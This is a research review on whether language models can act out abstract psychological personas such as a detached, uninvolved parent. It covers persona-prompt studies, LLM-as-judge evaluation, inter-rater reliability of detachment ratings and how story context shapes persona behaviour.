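# Whether language models can act out abstract psychological descriptions such as "detached" or "limited communication"

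## The question, and the example of the uninvolved parent

A persona prompt tells a language model what character to play, such as a stern examiner, a guarded patient or a cheerful shop assistant. People write these prompts for games, training exercises and research on human behaviour, mostly using everyday psychological words like "agreeable", "reserved" or "detached". These words name a quality but do not specify what the character should say. In recent years, a fair number of researchers have tested how far models can turn such qualities into matching behaviour.

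In an early study, *Simulating Family Conversations Using LLMs*, Ye and Gao (2024) had large language models play both parent and child in conversations, and gave the parent one of four parenting styles. The "uninvolved" parent was told to meet the child's basic needs "while generally remaining detached from your child's life" and to maintain only "a limited amount of communication". Some of this parent's replies were nevertheless long and helpful. Ye and Gao attributed this to the "abstract nature of psychological constructs", which they thought made it hard for a model to produce fitting text. The study is small and its models are now several generations old, but this explanation is still plausible.

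### How a chat model gets its manner

The models in question are chat models, which developers train in two phases. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting a story or an online argument well requires some working picture of the people in it, including their aims and how they talk. A pre-trained model can therefore continue the speech of many kinds of character, presumably including neglectful parents.

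In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters until the Assistant answers the way they want. According to Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) in *The Assistant Axis*, this may include training on selected conversations that follow instructions well, training against a written specification of good conduct, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the feedback method, people judge which answers they prefer, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict those judgements. The developers then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

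Chat models tend to be warm, cooperative and often talkative even when nobody asks them to be. This manner, usually called the assistant default, is very different from that of a parent who shrugs at a child's news. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal numerical states of three chat models answering as themselves, and compared them with the states of the same models showing each of 240 traits. For Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to the default included *patient*, *supportive* and *generous*, while *sarcastic* and *flippant* were among the furthest away. For Qwen 3 32B, *nonchalant* was one of the five most distant traits.

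A persona prompt is meant to move the model away from its default character, the Assistant, by describing someone else. It doesn't change the model's parameters. Developers typically put it in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used five such prompts for each of 275 characters, from *gamer* to *oracle*.

### Constructs, and the Big Five

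Detachment is a construct, a psychological quality that people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. The best-known constructs in personality research are the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity, a taste for the new), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Many studies of personas in chat models use these traits, largely because psychologists already have well-tested questionnaires for them. Detachment and parenting styles are not among the five, but they present the same difficulty, which is that no single act is enough to settle whether a person fits the description.

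Kuppens and Ceulemans (2018), in *Parenting Styles*, distinguish parenting practices, which are specific behaviours that an onlooker can see (going to a parent–teacher meeting, checking homework), from parenting styles, which are patterns of practices within the same parent. A style also shows in how a parent does things. *Social Variations in Perceived Parenting Styles among Norwegian Adolescents* mentions tone of voice, body language, inattention and bursts of temper. A chat model playing a parent in writing has no voice or body, so it can show detachment only through which words it uses and how many.

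### Two dimensions, four styles

The four styles go back to the psychologist Diana Baumrind, who described three of them (authoritarian, authoritative and permissive) from the 1960s on. Kuppens and Ceulemans recount that in the 1980s Eleanor Maccoby and John Martin reorganized the scheme around two dimensions, demandingness and responsiveness. Demandingness is how far a parent sets rules and expectations and backs them with supervision and discipline. Responsiveness is how far the parent notices and supports what the child needs. Authoritative parents are high on both, authoritarian parents are high only on demandingness, and permissive parents are high only on responsiveness. Parents who are low on both have a fourth style, which Baumrind had not originally included and which researchers call neglectful or uninvolved.

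The uninvolved parent is an odd part to play because the style is defined mostly by what the parent does not do. An authoritarian parent lays down rules, a permissive one gives affection, and an authoritative one does both, so an actor has something to perform. Ye and Gao drew on a clinical encyclopedia entry, StatPearls' *Types of Parenting Styles and Effects on Children* (2022), which describes uninvolved parents almost entirely by absence: no particular way of disciplining, limited communication, minimal nurturing, and few if any expectations. Their prompt for the uninvolved parent follows an earlier wording of the entry nearly phrase for phrase. That text was written to help clinicians recognise a kind of parent, so it gives an actor little direction. The only actions it describes are allowing freedom and covering basic needs.

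It also ties together qualities that can come apart. Cheng and Chan (2026), in *Revisiting Maternal and Paternal Parenting Styles*, analysed questionnaires from 8,333 pairs of Chinese parents and adolescents, using three questions about strictness and three about care and communication. About 24% of the fathers fell into a "disengaged" group, low on both counts. But a separate group of about 6.5% combined average discipline with extremely little warmth, and Cheng and Chan named these fathers "emotionally detached". So a father can be detached and still strict. The 2024 prompt rules that out by adding that the parent has few or no expectations, which means a model had several things to get right at once. (Emotional distance needs a fuller treatment of its own, especially where it borders on hostility.)

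### What the 2024 study did

Ye and Gao used two models: GPT-4-turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and Mixtral-8x7b-instruct, a smaller open model that they ran on a laptop. The parent was given one of the four style prompts, and the child was given a general prompt to talk about daily life, with questions, requests and casual chat allowed. Every parent prompt ended with the same instructions to use everyday language, always to respond as the parent, and not to repeat its objectives.

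The child spoke first, and the two took turns until each conversation had twelve messages. Each message was limited to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Ye and Gao also varied the model's memory of the conversation, giving it only the last message, the whole history, or the four earlier statements most similar to the current one. They ran five conversations for each combination of style, memory condition and model, 120 in all. They ran another 30 in the uninvolved style with few-shot prompting, adding five examples to the instruction.

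The researchers describe their analysis as mainly qualitative. They read the conversations and reported what they noticed, and they also counted words. The table shows their observations beside one of those counts, how often the word "to" occurs in the conversations where the model had some memory of what came before. Counting one common word is a crude way to measure how much was said, but it is informative here.

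| Style | Demands | Responsiveness | What Ye and Gao observed in the parent | "to", GPT-4-turbo | "to", Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | high | low | Always set firm limits; wanted tasks finished before the child's requests | 138 | 155 |
| Authoritative | high | high | Usually agreed, with detailed answers and questions about the child's state of mind | 412 | 251 |
| Permissive | low | high | Typically agreed quickly and with positive emotion | 209 | 191 |
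| Uninvolved | low | low | Fairly short replies, though sometimes detailed and with questions about the child; not clearly distinct from permissive | 37 | 158 |

By this measure, GPT-4-turbo's uninvolved parent said far less than its permissive one, while Mixtral's said nearly as much. GPT-4-turbo's vocabulary also fit the uninvolved description better. The fifty most common words in its uninvolved conversations include "whatever", "fine" and "later", while Mixtral's include "glad", "together" and "honey".

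Ye and Gao concluded that the conversations generally reflected all four styles. They had the impression that the uninvolved style was not fully distinct, and they give one example. In it, Mixtral's parent, who was meant to be uninvolved, offers to work through the maths homework with the child and then discusses at some length whether the family should get a dog. Ye and Gao did not conclude that the uninvolved style had failed, and their evidence could not have shown that. Nobody rated the parents for detachment or anything else, there was no scale and no comparison with real parents, and they do not report hiding from the reader which prompt produced which conversation.

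With the five examples added, Mixtral's replies became shorter and stopped asking about the child's feelings, which Ye and Gao judged consistent with the style. But the improved reply they print begins "Sure, I will help you with your homework", so the parent was briefer but almost as obliging. They judged GPT-4-turbo's uninvolved conversations generally good with the description alone, and even closer to it with the examples.

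Abstractness alone can't explain that last observation, because both models received the same abstract words and one of them apparently managed well enough. The outcome must also depend on the model. The topic may have mattered too. Under all four styles, most of Mixtral's conversations opened with the child asking for help with maths homework. Developers train assistants to respond to requests much like this, and an uninvolved parent is harder to play when the child keeps asking for help.

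In *SafeTalkCoach*, Tabarsi, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to generate realistic conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health. They compared their system with five baselines, one of which was Ye and Gao's method run with GPT-4o mini. The parents simulated by that method averaged 140 words a turn, compared with 47 in the new system and between 11 and 31 in the other four. If the 200-token limit still applied, their turns were nearly as long as it allowed. A language model judge gave them 4.96 out of 5 for warmth, the highest score of the six. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 20 dialogues by hand and found that the parent gave too much information in every one.

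None of this directly tests the uninvolved prompt, because Tabarsi and colleagues replaced the four styles with mothers and fathers of traditional or progressive attitudes, and did not tell these parents to be distant or brief. The re-run does show that when the persona leaves warmth and length open, the responses in this set-up tend towards the assistant default. Nearly all the other systems also scored high on warmth. Tabarsi and colleagues took this to mean that models have absorbed the norms of supportive parenting and follow them without instruction.

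### A failed maths test

In an example made up for this report, a chat model given the uninvolved prompt plays a parent whose child comes home and says, "I failed my maths test." The model could answer warmly and at length: "Oh no, I'm so sorry, that must feel awful. Shall we sit down after dinner and go through it together? One test doesn't say anything about how clever you are." It could be hostile: "Of course you did. You never listen." It could also say "Oh. Okay." or say nothing.

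The warm answer is the easiest to rule out as a usual response, because it is long and nurturing and shows the parent closely involved in the child's life. But the prompt includes the word "generally", so one such answer in a dozen might not be a serious error.

The hostile answer would suit the authoritarian parent better than the uninvolved one. A parent who is angry about a failed test had expected the child to pass, while an uninvolved parent has few or no expectations. The remark is also a kind of punishment, and the authoritarian parent's prompt calls for disapproval or punishment when the child falls short. A careless reader might still accept the answer as detached because it is short and has no warmth.

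"Oh. Okay." fits every clause. Saying nothing might fit too, and real parents of this kind surely do it, but the prompt specifies limited communication rather than none, and Ye and Gao's closing instruction to always respond as the parent ruled out silence.

A fifth answer, "That's fine, don't worry about it," causes more trouble than any of these. It is about as short as an indifferent reply and makes no demands. A permissive parent would say it to be kind, and an uninvolved one to end the conversation. The two styles are equally low on demands and differ only in responsiveness, so a model that cannot quite keep warmth out of its replies will portray an uninvolved parent as a permissive one. Ye and Gao had trouble telling these two styles apart, and a human reader given only this line could not say which parent had written it either.

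## What counts as faithful enactment, and who can judge it

A reply such as "That's fine, don't worry about it" is hard to score, partly because readers can judge it by several different standards. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines fidelity, the general quality being judged, as how far a model's behaviour "consistently reflects the psychological and stylistic characteristics of a target persona". The paper separates this from accuracy about the character's facts, since a model can recall that its character is a plumber with two children and still talk like an assistant. But the definition combines several requirements, and a reply can meet one and miss another.

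### Five tests

The most basic test is whether the model's behaviour differs from its assistant default in the direction the description implies. For an uninvolved parent, that means less warmth and fewer demands. A model playing this parent passes if it answers the child's news of a failed maths test with "Oh. Okay." and fails if it offers to go through the test together after dinner.

A reply can also change in the right direction but by too little or too much. The prompt specifies limited communication, so halving the comforting speech is not enough, but answering everything the child says with "Hm." is probably excessive.

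Other traits should stay the same unless the description gives a reason to change them. The reply "Of course you did. You never listen" is suitably cold and short, but it fails because it adds anger.

Raters need more than one reply to see whether behaviour varies sensibly between situations. "Oh. Okay." was a good answer to the failed test, but it would be a bad answer to "I've cut my hand and it won't stop bleeding," because the parent in the prompt is meant to cover basic needs. Judging persistence also requires a longer record. A parent who says "Oh. Okay." to the first message and is explaining fractions by the tenth has lost the character. A lapse can be hard to tell from a fitting change. If the parent suddenly becomes attentive, the model may have drifted back towards the assistant default, or the parent may have noticed that something is wrong, and a rater has to read what the child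 said to know which.

### Standards of comparison

Words like "too far" imply a standard, and one possible standard is what the prompt-writer intended. Ye and Gao used it when they read their own conversations. They chose the uninvolved style for their extra runs because they thought its characteristics "easy and clear". For some purposes nobody is better placed to judge than the prompt-writer. A game designer who wants a cold father, for example, knows whether the model has produced one. But writers know what they hoped to see, and may see it where a stranger would not. Their wording can also differ from their intention. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) wanted an introverted poetry expert that would answer "without unnecessary emotions or conversations". Their prompt described a "friendly" expert with a conversational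 tone, so a model that followed it closely could well disappoint them.

Expert opinion is less personal. A psychologist can say whether a reply fits the professional meaning of a construct, and should notice when a model has written a hostile reply instead of a detached one. Clinicians have judged simulated patients this way, as a later section describes. But experts can't know from expertise alone how often real uninvolved parents say "Oh. Okay.", and they also disagree with one another.

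Answering that kind of question requires records of real people. In *Child Temperament as a Moderator of Promoting First Relationships Intervention Effects*, researchers filmed parents and young children playing for 15 minutes. Trained coders scored each parent from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including one called Detachment and separate ones for intrusiveness and negative regard. Recordings like these can show how much detached parents differ from each other and how often they are warm anyway, which bears on degree and on variation between situations. They can't show what a particular prompt-writer wanted, and somebody still has to judge which of the filmed parents are detached. A parent's behaviour while playing with a toddler is also only a rough guide to how a detached person would behave in a typed exchange about maths.

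### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge. In the simplest version that Li and colleagues tried, the judge receives a personality profile, the dialogue so far and one reply, and rates the reply with a whole number from 1 (clearly inconsistent with the profile) to 5 (clearly consistent). Li and colleagues found that such judges often give high scores to replies that suit the conversation but not the character, which they attribute partly to a bias toward fluent and helpful text. If so, this is a particular problem for the uninvolved parent, who should be neither very forthcoming nor very helpful.

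Jayakumar and colleagues encountered a different error. They built two poetry experts from GPT-4o mini, one introverted and one extraverted, and asked them questions about Matthew Arnold's "Dover Beach" from a bank of 94. They used Google's Gemini as the judge so that no model would evaluate its own answers. Gemini labeled each answer "Introvert" or "Extrovert", using a definition that contrasted sociable, talkative people with reserved, cautious ones. It rated both experts as mostly introverted, and gave the extraverted one the "Extrovert" label only slightly more often. Yet the extraverted expert used emojis in every conversation and wrote longer answers on average. The judge's most common reasons were variants of "detailed explanation", which could describe an introverted or an extraverted expert.

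They also tried a trait classifier, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to predict Big Five scores from Reddit comments. It scored both experts low on extraversion, and the extraverted expert lower than the other. Jayakumar and colleagues blame the training data, which came from 7,134 introverted users and only 1,920 extraverted ones. They suspect a similar bias in the judge, though they couldn't inspect what Google had trained it on.

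The result is good evidence that neither instrument could tell the two experts apart, but weaker evidence that the judge was wrong about each answer. Both prompts asked for a friendly, conversational expert, and explaining a Victorian poem leaves little room for sociability. A human linguist who read the answers found the intended personality in most conversations, but marked some answers as showing no personality. The judge had to choose one personality or the other for every answer.

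*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a task that should be easier, identifying who is speaking. It used human-written dialogue from novels, Chinese screenplays, and videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels. Each item gave the model a line from a known character, a reply from an unknown one, and four or five candidates with profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, while 20 university students averaged 90.8%. In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 0.75 and Ron 0.10, because the measured tone sounded more like Hermione. Zhou and colleagues think that models rely on style, whereas people work out what the speaker is trying to do.

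These figures come from deliberately hard items. Zhou and colleagues kept only those where another model had given the right answer a probability of no more than 50%, and the students worked on a separate sample that a third model had confidently got wrong. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and those trained to reason at length did better than the rest. Zhou and colleagues also discarded every reply shorter than 25 tokens, on the grounds that something like "Exactly." gives too little to go on. That rule would also exclude "Oh. Okay." A detached character should give short replies like these, so judges have the least evidence where they need to assess detachment.

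More recent comparisons with human raters are mixed. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), which concerns memory in role-playing models, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. That is close to human agreement on which replies are better, but correlation doesn't show whether the model scored consistently higher or lower than the annotators. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared an LLM judge with one of the researchers on 50 personality ratings. The two gave the same score 62% of the time and were within a point of each other 88% of the time.

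Agreement between LLM and human raters also depends on the character. In *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulation of legal work, their scores for staying in role differed by an average of 0.42 points for lawyers and 1.31 for clients. The LLM marked clients down for sounding legally informed, which the human raters mostly didn't mind. Those raters were law students, who may be unusually tolerant of clients who talk like lawyers.

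### PRISM: rating one dimension at a time

Li and colleagues propose PRISM, which replaces the single overall rating with three narrower inferences. The judge model infers what the speaker is trying to get done (task framing), the speaker's attitude towards the other person (interpersonal stance), and the manner of wording (linguistic style). For each dimension, it chooses one of three labels (aligned with the persona, indeterminate, or contradictory), which the researchers word to fit the persona. For an agreeable persona, the aligned stance is "warm, accommodating, and harmony-managing" and the contradictory one is blunt or hard-edged.

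PRISM does not have the model write out a verdict. It takes the log-scores *s* that the model internally assigns to the three labels, here A, B and C, and turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of the aligned label A is

e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C))

and the fidelity score is the average of this probability over the three dimensions. To take invented numbers, the hostile answer to the failed maths test might get 0.9 for task framing, 0.2 for stance and 0.7 for style. Its overall score would be 0.6, and the researcher could see that stance was the problem. The method requires access to the model's internal scores, so Li and colleagues ran it on three open models.

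They tested it on dialogues where they already knew which reply belonged to which persona. In the easy set, they kept a reply and swapped its Big Five description for the opposite one, to test whether a judge can tell a trait from its opposite. In the hard set, they swapped in a description of some other trait, or a reply written for one, to test whether a judge can tell different traits apart. In one example from the hard set, a friend congratulates the character on finishing a book. The agreeable character thanks the friend for being so kind and selfless, while the incorrect reply, written for an extravert, proposes dinner and drinks. Another set used fictional characters such as Pinocchio.

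The table gives results for the hard set, where each correct match competes with two wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct match scored above both wrong ones | Pairs in the right order, ties counting half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, overall rating | 3.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, overall rating | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Mistral, PRISM | 54.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5, overall rating | 36.5% | 71.7% |
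| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4, overall rating after considering the three dimensions | 46.6% | 79.1% |
| Human raters, on a sample of 50 groups | 75.0% | 90.5% |

The middle column overstates PRISM's advantage because it counts a tie as a failure, and a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 5 produces many ties. Llama's 3.9% is far below the one in three that random scores without ties would achieve. When ties count as half, all three open models still gain 9 to 18 points from PRISM, but Qwen's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from more than 20 points to less than two. So PRISM helps weaker judges a good deal, but it is less clear that it beats a strong one. Finer scores have some value of their own, because Li and colleagues also found that moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale noticeably changed how well the same judge performed.

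Some of the wrong answers in the hard set are also debatable, which may be one reason the human raters scored no higher than 75%. For example, an agreeable person might well take a friend out to dinner.

PRISM gives high scores to replies that are clearly aligned with a trait but does not test whether they show it to the right degree, so a caricature could outscore a subtler performance. Detachment might also be hard to judge. In the agreeable example, the indeterminate label for stance covers replies that are "flat" or "generic", but a detached parent's replies should often be flat. A judge would need carefully worded labels to tell deliberate flatness from a lack of evidence.

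### Whether people agree on what "detached" looks like

A sceptic could argue that if people cannot agree on who is detached, a model has nothing definite to match, and a fidelity score only records the rater's taste. Psychologists commonly measure this agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people rated. It is 1 when raters agree completely and near 0 when they agree no better than chance.

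In *A psychometric evaluation of the NICHD Parent-Infant Interaction Scales* (Vaillancourt, Alyousefi-van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), trained observers rated videos of 38 parents with babies under three months old. Inter-rater reliability was 0.59 for the Detachment scale, compared with 0.81 for the parent's overall sensitivity. For Detachment, it was 0.44 during free play and 0.64 while the parent changed the baby's clothes, which upset more of the babies. Perhaps detachment is easier to see when a child needs something. The sample is small, and the figures are for the average of three raters, so a single observer's ratings would be less reliable. However, coders rating six-month-olds in *The role of infants' mother-directed gaze, maternal sensitivity, and emotion recognition* exceeded 0.80 on a set of scales that included detachment, after training against an experienced coder.

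Detachment is also the name of a trait in the DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis, where it means withdrawing from people and avoiding closeness in general. In *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* (Steijer, Steingrimsson and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians separately interviewed the same 38 patients. Their agreement was 0.51 on Detachment, compared with 0.10 on psychoticism (odd beliefs and perceptions). Some of the disagreement may be unrelated to the concept, because patients can tell two interviewers different things and one clinician had only four hours of informal training.

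In *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence*, the second rater listened to a recording of the first interview, and 83% of the reliability figures for the DSM-5 traits were good or very good. One notable exception was "restricted affectivity", or showing little emotion. The researchers suspect that some raters followed the label while others followed the scoring scheme, which goes in the opposite direction. Clearer instructions could prevent this inconsistency between raters.

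Film characters are closer to a model playing a part. In *Rating of personality disorder features in popular movie characters*, agreement was 0.88 for extraversion and 0.05 for openness. For schizoid features, which include emotional coldness and a preference for being alone, it was 0.36.

The sceptic is right that precision is limited, because people agree only moderately about detachment and nobody can score a model's detachment more finely than raters can agree on it. But "undefined" is too strong. Moderate agreement is well above chance, and it seems to improve when raters share a definition and practise using it. Two trained raters would very likely agree that the parent who offers to go through the maths test after dinner is not detached. A prompt that just says "detached" still leaves open whether the word refers to the parenting scale, the clinical trait or something looser.

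## From an abstract trait to a concrete action

Even when a prompt-writer has one sense of "detached" in mind, the model has to generate the character's reply when a child fails a test, asks for a dog or wants a lift to football practice. A detached parent might say "Oh. Okay." about the test and "Ask your mother" about the lift, and might agree to the dog because that is quicker than arguing. These replies have little in common on the surface, and a devoted parent could give any one of them on a bad day.

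### A trait as a summary of acts

*The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) builds an account of personality around this looseness. It treats a trait as a summary of how often a person does certain things. "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary has performed more arrogant acts than people normally do, so a single arrogant or modest remark would not settle whether the description is true. The description also doesn't explain why Mary behaves that way. Buss and Craik compare traits to the brittleness of glass. "Brittle" describes the glass's tendency to shatter, while its molecular structure explains that tendency.

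The acts that express a trait form a category with no sharp boundary. Buss and Craik asked raters to imagine a true red, then an orange-red and a purple-red, and to judge in the same way how good an example of a trait each act was. One of their six traits was aloofness, which is close to detachment. Answering in monosyllables when someone tried to start a conversation ranked among the best examples of it. Gazing into the fireplace while others chatted ranked somewhat lower, and visiting a museum alone was near the edge of the category.

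*The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions* (Buss and Craik, 1981) examined whether aloofness could consist mainly of things a person fails to do, which would make it hard to describe through actions. The same concern applies to the uninvolved parent. Buss and Craik asked 88 students to think of the most aloof people they knew and write down what those people had done. After removing repeats and vague entries, they had 89 acts, short of the 100 they had easily collected for both gregariousness and submissiveness, so they asked eight personality psychologists for more. The acts that raters judged most typical included showing no emotion on meeting a long-lost friend at the airport, hiding in the bedroom when visitors came, and telling a friend one had no time for her. Buss and Craik concluded that aloofness has acts of its own as well as omissions. This is encouraging for anyone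 writing a prompt, although a parent who exists only as text can't perform the physical acts.

A single act is weak evidence of the trait. In the same paper, 147 students reported which acts they had ever performed and filled in two questionnaires about how sociable they were. On average, one aloof act correlated with the questionnaires at only −0.07 or −0.08. The number of acts a student had performed from the 25 most typical ones correlated more strongly, at −0.36 and −0.39, while a count of the 25 least typical acts had almost no relation to either questionnaire. The 1983 paper gives an average correlation of only 0.07 between one aloof act and another, so a student who ignored acquaintances in the street was barely more likely than others to read a book in company. These figures rest on students' memories of their own behaviour, but they suggest that aloof people differ in which aloof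 acts they perform.

Buss and Craik therefore distinguish consistency in a single act from consistency in a trait, which only requires a person to keep performing acts from the same category at a similar rate. A parent who says "Oh. Okay." to every message is repeating one act, and a more convincing portrayal would use different detached acts as the conversation changes. To do this, a model has to know which acts belong to the trait, how typical each one is and how often a detached person does them, and then pick one that fits what the child has just said.

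Researchers have begun to count the acts of language models too. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 27,803 recordings of AI agents working on tasks such as programming and research, and measured 318 features of what the agents did and how they wrote. To count as a trait, a feature had to be stable within a task, carry over to other tasks and differ between models. Three quarters of the features failed at least one of these tests. The remaining 79 reduced to six broad tendencies, including talkativeness. So models do have some habits that a persona prompt must shift.

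### The pull of the story

If behaviour depends so much on the task, the same persona may act quite differently in different surroundings. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested this with three text games that share a structure but tell different stories. The model plays a student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer fixing an IT fault, or a detective looking for a stolen diamond in a Victorian mansion.

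Every game has four stages in a fixed order, starting with the general kind of problem and ending with its solution. At each turn the model picks from a menu: read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source only once per stage, and it carries only its last answer into the next stage.

Wang and colleagues wrote ten personas, each describing a style of learning in about 80 words, and used the same descriptions in every game. The "social collaborative" learner prefers conversation, and the "big-picture conceptual" learner looks for overall patterns. The researchers avoided orders such as "always read before talking" because these would have made it trivial to carry a persona from one game to another. They ran each persona three times in each of seven scenarios per game with each of Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, for a total of 1,890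 sessions. The table gives the average share of each action across the ten personas, as a range over the three models. The remaining actions were moves between locations.

| Game | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island disease | 21–27% | 29–39% | 3–6% |
| IT fault | 52–63% | 6–8% | 4–7% |
| Mansion theft | 36–46% | 14–21% | 14–19% |

For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times more variance than the persona, depending on the model and the action. The gap was smaller for moving around, and for Llama the persona mattered slightly more than the story there.

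Wang and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training text, where medical stories tend to involve consultations, IT stories documentation, and crime stories forensic tests. They predicted that a fourth game, set in a professional kitchen, would involve more talking than the average of the other three, and GPT-4o did talk more there (21% of actions compared with 18%). They also argue that the models weren't just adapting sensibly to each game. Reading more was associated with more success in the IT game, but talking more on the island was associated with less success for GPT-4o and slightly more for Llama. The games also differ a little in other ways. The IT game has five characters to talk to and the other two original games have seven, but that can hardly explain a nearly fivefold difference in talking between the IT game and the island.

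Personas still mattered within a single game. In the IT game they accounted for up to 64% of the variation in behaviour, so a designer who needs a cold father in only one setting has less to worry about. Even there, some personas were much easier to recognise than others. A classifier trained to tell the ten personas apart by their behaviour identified the social collaborative one 90.5% of the time in the IT game, where the others rarely talked, and 42.9% of the time on the island, where talking was common. Detachment would presumably also be easiest to see in situations where other characters would get involved.

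When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on one game and applied it to another, it was right 10.4% of the time, which is about chance. This result overstates how fragile the personas were. After training on the IT game, the classifier labelled 97% of the island sessions "social collaborative", apparently because all the personas talk more on the island. The personas could still have differed from one another in the same ways as in the IT game.

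### A measure of consistency between stories

Wang and colleagues' main measure, the Behavioral Consistency Index, removes the effect that a story has on everyone. They recorded 16 features of each session, such as the share of talking, the number of turns per stage and the share of locations visited. They averaged each feature for each persona in each game, then expressed it as a distance from that game's overall average:

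z = (b − μ) / σ

Here *b* is the persona's average, *μ* is the average for the game and *σ* is the standard deviation. A persona that talks more than the others in a game gets a positive *z* for talking, however much they all talk. Each persona therefore has a profile of 16 *z*-values per game, and the index is the average correlation *r* between its three profiles:

BCI = [r(island, IT) + r(island, mansion) + r(IT, mansion)] / 3

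An index near 1 means the persona stands out in the same way in every game, and an index near 0 means its behaviour in one game doesn't predict its behaviour in another. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels 1,000 times, 5% of the results were above +0.33, so values below that could easily be due to chance.

The social collaborative persona had the highest average across the three models, at +0.44, and the big-picture persona had the lowest, at −0.13. But the results depended heavily on the model. The confident decisive persona scored +0.73 in Llama and −0.15 in GPT-OSS.

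To explain the differences between personas, Wang and colleagues propose behavioural anchors, features that a persona shifts in the same direction by more than 0.3 standard deviations in every game. The phrase "prefers learning through conversation" corresponds directly to the talk action. In Llama, the persona with this phrase had six anchors and the big-picture persona had none. Across all 30 combinations of model and persona, the number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in the index. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions, because a persona that shifts many features the same way in every game will have similar profiles across games. Changing the words of a description is a better test of whether concrete language is responsible.

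### Removing the concrete words

For this test, Wang and colleagues rewrote the social collaborative persona without its action words. "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" became "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". GPT-4o then played 63 sessions with each version.

| Measure | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, island and IT | −0.23 | −0.18 |
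| Correlation, island and mansion | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Correlation, IT and mansion | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| **Consistency index** | **+0.22** | **+0.01** |
| Talking relative to average (*z*), island | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Talking relative to average (*z*), IT | +0.88 | +0.34 |
| Talking relative to average (*z*), mansion | +0.72 | +0.15 |

Wang and colleagues report a 95% drop in consistency, but the original +0.22 was already below the +0.33 that chance can produce, and most of the drop comes from one pair of games. The figures for talking are more persuasive. The rewritten persona still talked more than average in every game, but the margin shrank by 60 to 80%.

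They repeated the experiment with a "coverage-focused" persona, who wants to examine each source once. Removing the concrete words lowered its index from +0.862 to +0.370, a much larger effect from a much higher starting point. The starting point is puzzling because the same persona has an index of about zero in the main results for GPT-4o. The researchers say its profile there is flat because its words point to every kind of action. Perhaps the index varies a lot between runs, or depends on which other personas it is compared with.

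The wording probably mattered, but it isn't clear that concreteness was the reason. The rewritten description is full of rare academic terms, including "intersubjective knowledge construction", so the experiment changed both how abstract and how familiar the language was. "Detached" is also abstract, but it is an ordinary word that appears often in any chat model's training data. A fairer comparison would have used a general but plain description, such as "a people person who values what others think".

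The researchers also rewrote a reminder that the model received at each stage. The original began "Start with conversations to get oriented", which is close to an order. The new version recommended "collaborative sense-making". The model may have talked less partly because it no longer had a clear instruction about what to do first.

The number of action words in a persona also did not reliably predict how well a classifier could recognise it in a new game. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.55, and none was statistically significant. With only ten personas, this is weak evidence that the words don't matter. The word list was rather odd too. It included "thorough" and "comprehensive", which describe a manner, but left out "skim", which is surely an action. The "quick intuitive" persona, who skims and moves on, ranked second for consistency. Because of that omission, Wang and colleagues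 treat it as a case of distinctive behaviour without action words.

Consistency between stories also differs from fidelity to the description within one. A model that turned every detached character into an angry one in all three games would get a high index. A fitting change of behaviour, such as ignoring a failed test but bandaging a cut hand, can look like inconsistency.

The story still influenced GPT-4o's behaviour when the instruction named a specific action. In another trial, Wang and colleagues told the model to devote at least 60% of its actions to either reading, talking or testing. The chosen action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of instruction and game, but its share still varied between games by 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 points without the instruction. In the mansion game, the instruction to run tests had no effect, and tests stayed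 at just under a fifth of all actions. The researchers say the detective story had already raised testing to its limit. The rule against using a source twice in a stage may also have made the 60% target hard to reach.

### Adding a step between trait and action

A designer can leave the persona as written and have the model work out what it implies before acting. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, compared two ways of doing this in PERIL, a game modelled loosely on Risk, where players try to conquer a map. Before the game, the language model sets weights for a list of rules, such as attacking the player who holds the most regions or attacking only with twice the enemy's numbers. During play, a program picks each move at random, with higher odds for moves that the weighted rules support.

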